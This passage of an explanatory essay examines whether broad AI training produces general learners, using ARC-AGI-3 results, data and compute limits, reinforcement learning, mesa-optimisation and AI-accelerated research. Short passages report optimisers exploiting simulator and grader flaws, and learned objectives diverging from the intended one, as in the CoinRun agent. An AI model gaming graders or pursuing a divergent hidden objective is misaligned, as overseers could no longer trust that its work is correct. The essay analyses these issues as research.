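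According to the accompanying paper, *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, 55 are semi-private and available only for tests that the organisers run, and another 55 are reserved for a competition. The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number taken by first-time human players. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. An agent could therefore score 25% by finishing every level in twice the baseline number of actions, or by finishing a few levels in few actions and failing the rest.

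The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), bases the human figure on the upper median of people's first attempts. The 100% for humans is a reference line, so an individual player could score well below it.

In March, the best of the leading models scored 0.51% on the semi-private games. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. The low score still puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. With settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

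ARC Prize's September article, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, now distinguishes two set-ups. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses longer conversations. The table combines that article's figures with ARC Prize's results up to November and the newer Standard scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

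| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's Standard run cost about $26,000 and its best Provider Adapter run about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. Letting the model think harder reduced the cost. At medium effort on the Standard harness, it scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,000, because it took more actions and so needed more calls to the model. ARC Prize also reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics within days of publication, so the finer details of that comparison deserve some caution.

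The headline of Constantin's article is a little unfair to the model. As ARC Prize describes it, the Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. It mainly stops the model from losing its earlier reasoning, and a person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play badly. These scores show that the best models can now learn this kind of game from scratch in fewer actions than most people need, though they cost much more than a person would charge.

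Zeng and colleagues' own harness, Schema, gives models far more help. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. With no change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it, although Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The model evidently had most of the abilities it needed in July but did not organise them for itself. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using this kind of method unprompted on ARC Prize's harnesses, turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

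Smaller systems can also learn the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model on one graphics card for nine hours, with no internet access. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to its own files and reread them later, and nobody trained its weights on the test games.

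Its average score may hide a pattern in its failures, if they resemble those of another system, SARBLOH. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that SARBLOH cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, typically using about three-quarters as many actions on them as the human baseline. It failed mostly on levels whose workings it never figured out. Such an agent uses fewer actions than people on most levels and cannot solve some others, but its average could make it look slightly worse than people on all of them.

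Skill at the earlier ARC puzzles has not always carried over either. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of static puzzles, but 2.55% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Part of the gap may come from the harness, but a strong general puzzle-solver should not score so much lower on the games.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra's symbolic models impressive. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects it to work best where a computer can check the result.

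### General skill or wider coverage?

Each of these findings fits two accounts of what broad training does. In the first, a system that has practised enough kinds of task learns how to learn, and can then pick up tasks unlike any of them. In the second, training widens the range of tasks a system can do, but tasks outside that range stay as hard as ever. Kriuk takes the second view and compares scale to "a very long pier", which reaches further out without crossing the gap. He accepts that large models cover a huge range of tasks, but points out that people still choose the prompts and the data that adapt the models to new ones. Schema is an example of such help, and GPT-6 Astra needed less of it.

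The rise from 0.51% in March to almost 100% in early September does not establish whether skill carries over to tasks outside the training. The public games show developers what the hidden ones are like, and a company could generate thousands of imitations for training. Its model would then be very good at learning that particular genre of game, as AdA was with its simulated rooms. The rules of each hidden game would still be new to the model, so this is more than a fixed skill, but it is much less than the ability to learn anything a person can.

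So far, the evidence best supports a position between the two accounts. Varied training produces an ability to learn, but that ability extends only about as far as the range of tasks in the training. To outperform people at every task this way, developers would need either training varied enough that every human task falls within its range, or a system whose ability to learn eventually stops depending on that variety. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is best on every conceivable problem, but outperforming people doesn't require one, because people don't learn every conceivable problem either. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but is nearly impossible for a person to play in their head.

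To distinguish between the accounts, researchers could train several models on equal amounts of data drawn from different numbers of fields, then count how many attempts each model needs to reach an average person's standard in a field that none of them had seen. The figures below are invented.

| Fields in training | Attempts needed if coverage only widens | Attempts needed if a general skill develops |
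|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 |

The main difficulty in testing a model on a field left out of its training is removing every trace of that field. Chess games are easy enough to remove, but chess also turns up in novels, programming exercises and articles about Garry Kasparov. Repeating the test with models as large as the best current ones would also be expensive.

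ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, according to Faisal. Scores from models finished before the release will be much better evidence than scores from six months later, when companies will have had time to practise on the public examples. Near-zero results followed by another steep climb would support the sceptics, provided that ordinary people find the new tasks no harder than the old ones. High first-day scores from a model with a general-purpose harness would be the best evidence yet that broad training produces a general learner.

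## Are data and compute the limit?

Broader training takes more data and computation. If developers run short of either, blind optimisation might stall before it surpasses people, even if it could surpass them in principle.

### The stock of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much public text people have written. Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of this is good enough to train on, but developers can use it several times. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens.

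The largest data sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The median forecast for using up the stock was therefore 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Developers would use it up about a year sooner if they trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

As of late 2026, leading companies keep the size of their data sets secret, but the computation they use allows a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 18 trillion tokens. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that recent Claude models used 60 tokens per active weight, which would raise the total for the same run to 32 trillion. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than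 10²⁶ operations, so they may have trained on only about a tenth of the effective stock.

Good data can still be scarce. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already making extra pretraining less worthwhile. This could be true even though the total stock is large, because most of it is ordinary web pages, and a record of how an engineer tracked down a fault is much rarer. Some languages are short of text too. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, which on the estimate above is under 7 trillion tokens before any filtering. The Chinese government plans to build national data sets by 2028.

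Running out of text might also matter less than it sounds. Under the corrected scaling formula given earlier, a model trained on 300 trillion fresh tokens would have a loss only about 0.01 higher than unlimited text could achieve. But nobody has tested the formula near that size, and even a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability.

### Stretching the supply

Developers could look for more human text in private posts and messages, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Data sets grow so fast that this would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

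Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text, or adding computer code, can make up for losing up to three-quarters of the training text. But the model learns less from each further pass, and no amount of repetition makes a data set more useful than about 3 to 15 times as much new text. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a gain of up to fivefold from repetition, so developers can't count that gain again.

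Models can also write their own training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of the original data.

Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain rare disease, and a model has learned that proportion perfectly. If the model generates a million new documents, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those documents will learn nothing about the disease, and neither will any later model in the chain. If each model is trained only on a million documents generated by the previous one, the chance that the disease has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. Real models also make mistakes, which later models learn from their output.

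Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in several types of model in *Nature* in 2024. *Model Collapse* (2026), from the AI-critical blog The AI Downside, recounts their work and describes the problem as urgent because AI now writes so much of the web. In August, the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT came out.

But collapse depends on discarding the original data. If developers add the model's documents to the human ones instead of replacing them, every later model can still learn from the document about the disease. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that it avoided collapse. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each data set replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if the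 data accumulate.

Developers have no reason to throw away the human text they already have, so model collapse is unlikely to stop progress. But avoiding collapse only ensures that the added model-written text does little harm. To teach a model something new, that text usually has to contain information from outside the model. In mathematics, a checker can supply some of this information. A model writes many solutions, the checker rejects the wrong ones, and the next model trains on the rest.

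### Building places to practise

Where text is scarce, developers build practice environments for AI models. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these to video games. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, a task to complete in it and an automatic test of the result. The model attempts the task many times, and every attempt produces new data.

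Building these environments takes a lot of skilled work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that makes them, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, who runs another company that builds them, told the publication Transformer that the supply of human experts limits how fast his company can work. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples.

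Forethought also expects training data to become harder to improve once models match the best experts. Until then, a company can hire more skilled people to demonstrate a task. After that, models will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this will slow progress but not stop it, because creating a hard problem and checking its answer is often easier than solving it.

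Reed objects that for most jobs, people have written about the work but left no record of doing it. Claude, for example, writes convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Reed compares training on descriptions of work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He argues that more efficient learning would not help where there are no data to learn from. Code is an exception, since the text of a program is the work itself.

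That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to train a system on text alone to outperform humans at every task. It is less serious where a model can easily generate the missing experience. For example, there were no records of anyone playing the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, but the best models learned them by playing.

### Text and the senses

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks training on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his arithmetic. A large model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte a second. That comes to 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds to 10¹⁴, so a child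 takes in about as much data in four years as the model gets from all that text.

His argument would help explain why children can learn language from so few words. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. GPT-3 was trained on 500 billion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many. Perhaps children need fewer words because they can see what the words refer to.

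But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much someone can learn from them. Two successive moments of a child's view of a wall contain almost the same information. A commenter on the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. People who have never seen anything can reach the same level of intelligence as everyone else, so LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes of vision can't be necessary for it. (They do have touch and movement, which a text model lacks.)

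Since LeCun made this argument, models trained mainly on text have produced the new mathematics described earlier, among other results. Genewein and colleagues list a system that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and one that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These results show that the gap between text and the senses is no barrier to expert intellectual work, though they do not strictly refute a claim about text alone, because the leading models also learn from images and by trial and error.

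The argument is more persuasive about physical work. No book describes how hard to grip a wet plate in enough detail for a robot to learn it by reading. LeCun's proposal, JEPA, learns from video by predicting an abstract description of what comes next. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains that predicting every pixel instead produces a blurry average, because most of the detail is unpredictable. The supply of video is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images and video on the web are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens, which they think is too little to prevent a data shortage.

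### How fast compute grows

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Each year, better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Effective compute therefore grows 11.25-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to 10.

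All three figures are uncertain, and Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of six for algorithms. The table shows how long a hundredfold gain would take under different assumptions.

| What improves | Growth per year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and spending | 3.75 times | 3.5 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 3.1 |
| All three | 11.25 times | 1.9 |
| All three, with the higher figure for algorithms | 22.5 times | 1.5 |

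The second row suggests that progress would slow but remain fast if spending stopped growing. That assumes the three trends are independent, and they probably aren't. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements work better in larger training runs. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that stopped increasing its computing power would gain less from such improvements. Davidson expects the effect to be fairly small, given how he thinks companies measure progress.

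Some of the progress credited to algorithms may come from better data. Forethought thinks this fraction could be large. If so, a shortage of good data would also slow the growth of effective compute.

### Smaller training runs than expected

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records for capability. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN notes. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025.

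Two earlier OpenAI models show that raw compute can be a poor guide to capability. GPT-4.5 had about ten times as much pretraining as the models before it and predicted text better than o3. But o3, which had far more training in reasoning, scores 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, while GPT-4.5 scores 137.

Forecasts based on raw compute can therefore be badly wrong about dates. Suppose a forecaster calculates that an ability would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, when the largest runs use 10²⁶. If only hardware and spending improved, companies would reach it in three and a half years. If algorithms improved too, companies would reach it in less than two years with a run of only about 10²⁷ operations, before the 10²⁸ run that the forecaster was waiting for.

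The stock of text will last longer than forecast if smaller training runs produce the same progress. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock when training runs reached about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

Laws that apply only to models above a training-compute threshold have the same weakness. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. Anthropic now suggests 10²⁵.

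Computing power still matters, as McCandlish and Kaplan both say. The earlier claim covers only "most" Claude models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Transformer, AI companies use most of their research computing to produce data and run experiments, rather than for final training runs, and the better algorithms come out of those experiments.

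### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning needs no stock of text because each attempt produces its own data, but an attempt may teach the model very little. Toby Ord, the philosopher who expects hard-to-check abilities to lag, explains why in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

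H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of one bit of information when the model's chance of success is 50%, but only 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%, so a model that nearly always fails learns little from another failure.

Ord estimates that pretraining provides about three bits of information per token. The table compares a one-minute task with a 30-day task, for a model that writes 100 tokens a second throughout.

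| | One minute | One month |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 6,000 | 259 million |
| Most information from the result | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information from pretraining on as many tokens | 18,000 bits | 780 million bits |
| Time for 1,000 copies to collect a million bits | 17 hours | 82 years |

A million copies could collect the same information in a month, but they would write 259 trillion tokens to do it, nearly as many as the effective stock of human text.

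Ord gives several reasons not to take the comparison too literally. Developers can sometimes award partial marks, which carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a plan worked, whereas many pretraining bits describe the exact wording of hasty internet comments.

More importantly, a learner can see more than the final result. During a month-long project, a model might read test reports, customers' complaints and its own earlier mistakes. It can learn from these by trying to predict them, or by keeping notes as the best ARC-AGI-3 players do. Someone who spends a month on a failed project learns much more than that it failed. The one-bit limit therefore applies to an optimiser that uses only the final score, and is weaker for a system whose inner loop learns during the project.

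Reinforcement learning has worked very well in practice. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, a speed-up that came with reasoning models. Ord's best explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at a narrow range of tasks. Pretraining on everything people write improved thousands of skills that nobody had aimed at, and he expects fewer of these unplanned gains as developers rely more on rewards.

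Reinforcement learning may also become expensive. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

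### When the world sets the pace

If a task that takes a person a month can be done entirely on a computer, a model may finish it in hours and try again the same day. Faster computers don't help when the delay comes from outside the computer, such as the time a patient takes to recover or a company takes to find customers for a new product.

Trial and error is extremely slow and expensive in medical research. Suppose one trial of a drug for Alzheimer's disease takes five years and costs $100 million. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games. Running that many drug trials would cost $490 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year, and most of the treatments a blind optimiser tried would be useless or dangerous. Safety concerns have slowed learning even in much simpler cases, such as self-driving cars, because developers can't let a car crash thousands of times on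 public roads to learn what works.

Running a company is also difficult because nobody can repeat the attempt. The reinforcement learning described earlier compares several answers to the same question, but a company can't go back to January and try another strategy with the same customers and rivals. That makes it hard to tell whether a decision was good or just lucky.

People face this problem too. Even an experienced founder has run only a handful of companies, and no doctor has worked on thousands of five-year trials. People rely on shorter tasks, other people's experience and an understanding of how things work. A machine doesn't need millions of long trials to outperform them if it can use the same sources at least as well. The text that models train on already includes some of this information, such as the published results of drug trials and the histories of many failed companies.

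Simulation can supply more trials if the simulator is accurate. Building an accurate simulator is realistic for chess and often for a machine part, but much harder for a market. Reed argues that a company's customers reveal what they want only when someone offers them a product, so the data needed to simulate them don't exist yet. An optimiser also tends to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Reed cites a well-known programming benchmark where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accepted.

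Developers can shorten the wait by rewarding early signs of success, such as a change in a patient's blood. This gives the optimiser more to learn from, but early signs are proxies, and a drug can improve blood test results without helping the patient.

Forethought is more hopeful about transfer between tasks. A training procedure often works on new tasks, even though the network it trained may not. AlphaZero's procedure, for example, worked for both chess and Go. Developers could therefore look for a procedure that learns quickly from few examples, test it on very different digital tasks, and then use it in the real world. Forethought calculates that recording 1,000 people's work for four months would give a model about 300 years of experience of their job to learn from.

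But those 300 years would include no project longer than four months. A model trained on them would learn how people make decisions at work, but very little about how those decisions turned out five years later. Reed also doubts that developers could recognise a good learning procedure without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

### Testing for it

The dispute is about whether systems will keep getting better at long tasks when they have had few real trials of that length. So far they have improved quickly. METR measures the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a human. For o3 this was about an hour and a half. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, it was at least 16 hours, according to an Anthropic text reposted by 53AI.

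That is more than three doublings, but it doesn't settle the question, because companies don't publish how many long tasks their models practise on. METR's tasks also tend to be technical computer work, where a model can finish in far less time than a person and the result is usually easy to check.

A developer could test this better by training several copies of a model with equal computation but different limits on the length of practice tasks, such as an hour, a day and a week. Each copy would then attempt several-month projects whose results depend on other people, such as running a small shop. If the copy trained on one-hour tasks did about as well as the others, and better than experienced shopkeepers, a shortage of long trials would not be much of an obstacle. If each copy did well only on projects about as long as its practice tasks, Reed would be right that systems need long experience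 in the real world.

Such tests are slow for the same reason that such training is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR said that Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR could test without new tasks. Comparing models with people on 50 projects that each last a month, with three people attempting each one, would take 150 months of skilled human work.

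## How blind is the process in practice?

Developers supply the data and computing power, decide what a network should learn and how, and step in when training goes wrong. Each step of gradient descent is blind, but developers supervise the process, which no one did for natural selection. Some of the progress credited to blind optimisation may therefore be due to developers' deliberate choices.

### What people decide

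Before training starts, someone has to choose the kind of network, its depth and width, its starting weights, and the size of each step. Someone also has to choose the data, the loss or reward, the tests used to decide which version to keep, and when to stop. Kriuk counts at least fifty such decisions in a typical project, and sometimes several hundred. The choice of data may matter most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data.

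People also intervene during a run. *OPT* (2022), by Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta, describes training a language model with 175 billion weights. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the loss shot up, they went back to an earlier copy of the model and lowered the learning rate to make the steps smaller. Gradient descent doesn't correct a step size that is too large, as the earlier example with a single weight showed.

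Training looks like a directed search with a blind inner step. Fifty design decisions with four options each allow 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, and testing one at full scale can cost millions of dollars. Researchers rule out nearly all of them without testing because they have some idea of what will fail. The training text also provides direction, since a model that learns to predict proofs benefits from the efforts of people who were trying to prove something.

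But people specify very little of the finished system. Nobody chose Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, or could have. If people make fifty design choices, each among four options, they specify 100 bits. On Ord's estimate of three bits per token, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens supplied about four trillion bits.

Much of the steering is also trial and error. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher, tried several variants of one component of a language model and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Many later models use one of those variants. Shazeer did roughly what selection does, varying a part and keeping what scored well.

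Counting bits understates what people contribute, since one bad choice of step size can ruin a whole run. Kriuk adds that the need for human direction has grown with scale, because a leading model in 2026 takes far more people to build than a narrow one did in 2016. But the newer model also does far more, so the larger staff doesn't show that a given level of ability needs more direction than before.

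### Automating the choices

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed handing these decisions to an algorithm too. On what he calls the manual path, researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then face the enormous job of fitting them together. He lists more than fifty candidate components and expects that others are missing. An "AI-generating algorithm" would instead learn the network's layout, its learning rule, and the environments it trains in.

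Clune's case rests partly on the history of computer vision. Researchers first programmed vision by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole system, which worked better. By 2019 automated search had also found the best-scoring network layout for ImageNet. Clune also argues that his approach is the only one known to work, because evolution produced human intelligence that way.

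He thought this path would probably reach general AI first, though he was very unsure. Even his algorithm would need people to supply some ingredients, such as the kinds of artificial neuron it builds with. Evolution used far more computation than researchers have available, so they would have to work out which of its features to copy, which takes a good deal of foresight.

Clune called the third part, generating environments, the hardest, and people still do much of that work. The engineer at Mechanize, for example, spends a week on one practice environment. DeepMind's AdA trained on automatically chosen tasks, but in a world its researchers had designed.

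An algorithm that invents its own tasks also has to keep inventing worthwhile ones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Output is novel if it becomes harder to predict the further it goes beyond what the observer has studied so far, and learnable if studying more of it makes the rest easier to predict. A ticking clock isn't novel and television static isn't learnable, but a growing body of mathematics could be both.

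Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended and that developers could build such a system on large pretrained models. That would automate much of the search, but the search would still be directed, because it would start from a model trained on human writing and its discoveries would have to be relevant to people.

### Learning and planning inside the network

Even a blind outer loop can produce a network that itself learns. Shivam Garg and colleagues showed this for very simple problems in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). They trained a network on prompts that each contained examples of a randomly chosen rule. In a simplified version, one prompt might contain 1 → 3, 2 → 6 and 5 → ?, where the answer is 15, and the next prompt would use a different multiplier.

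Because the multiplier changes with every prompt, memorising it doesn't help, and the network can reduce its loss only by working out the rule from the examples in the prompt. After training, it did about as well on new rules as least squares, the standard statistical method, with no change to its weights.

Networks can also learn to plan. In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Although pretraining had scored the model one token at a time, it had chosen a rhyme in advance and written towards it. Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans in an agent trained by trial and error on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, though nobody had built a planning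 procedure into it. Changing the plan inside the network changed the agent's moves.

Hubinger and colleagues call a learned system a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They expect such systems because searching for answers can take less storage than memorising them. Suppose an agent must solve 1,000 mazes, each with 50 left-or-right turns. Storing every route takes 50,000 bits. A program that searches for a way out might take only a few thousand, and it would also work on new mazes. Training on varied tasks therefore favours search, but training that rewards quick responses works against it, because search takes time.

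The objective inside the system may differ from the one in the training code. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin might have been planning to reach the far right or might just have had a habit of running that way, and its behaviour doesn't reveal which. The evidence of planning in Claude and the Sokoban agent is also limited. Choosing a rhyme in advance requires foresight but not a lasting goal.

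### Why a general agent needs a model of its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at enough different goals must have some form of foresight. They assume a world with fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and picks actions without randomness. It counts as competent if, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

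Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must pull it 100 times, and its first move must commit it to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If k is 60, a competent agent will choose "more than 60", which happens about 98% of the time. If k is 80, it will choose "at most 80". Its choice switches when k is near 70, so dividing the switching point by 100 gives approximately the lever's success rate. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete table of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

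For this lever, the largest possible error depends on the agent's ability as follows.

| Longest goal (steps) | Success compared with the best possible | Largest error in P |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100% | 0.065 |
| 101 | 50% | 0.092 |
| 10,001 | 100% | 0.0065 |
| 10,001 | 10% | 0.020 |

An agent that can reach very distant goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if the agent usually fails. The bound is much looser for rare events. If the lever worked once in a thousand pulls, even a perfect agent at 101 steps could be wrong by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. Agents that pursue only immediate results needn't have a model at all, because they only need to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

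The theorem's assumptions don't hold in much of real life, where people see only part of what is going on and some mistakes are irreversible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world or act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain a world model.

The theorem is consistent with the network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law, because that network had one narrow job and the theorem concerns agents with many goals. Even for those agents, it guarantees only a table of consequences, which may fall well short of an understanding of why they happen.

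In the theorem, the agent pursues whatever goal it is given, and any goals of its own are not considered. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses that model when it acts. A general agent could therefore meet every condition of the theorem without being a mesa-optimiser.

### Models in the outer loop

Developers now use trained models to improve other programs, including the ones that train models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, works like this:

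1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives any version a score.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model.
3. The model proposes a change to the code.
4. A computer runs the new version and scores it.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

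AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, so the search doesn't commit to one idea too early. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes, so it had slightly improved the training process for the kind of model it depends on.

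Selection is still blind, since it only keeps the best scorers, but the changes are no longer random. The bit string with five zeros took about 23 random flips to finish. If something that could read the string picked a zero nine times out of ten, it would take fewer than six on average. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes the changes because it can read a program and guess what might improve it. A person still chooses the problem and writes the test.

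### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the effect on a whole company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team had 11 weeks, internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

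The doubling is uncertain. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

If AI did cause the doubling, it must have increased researchers' output far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress also depends on compute for training and experiments, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. She estimates that researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times as much by now, because they make the easy discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times as much. Cotra works at METR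 but took no part in the assessment.

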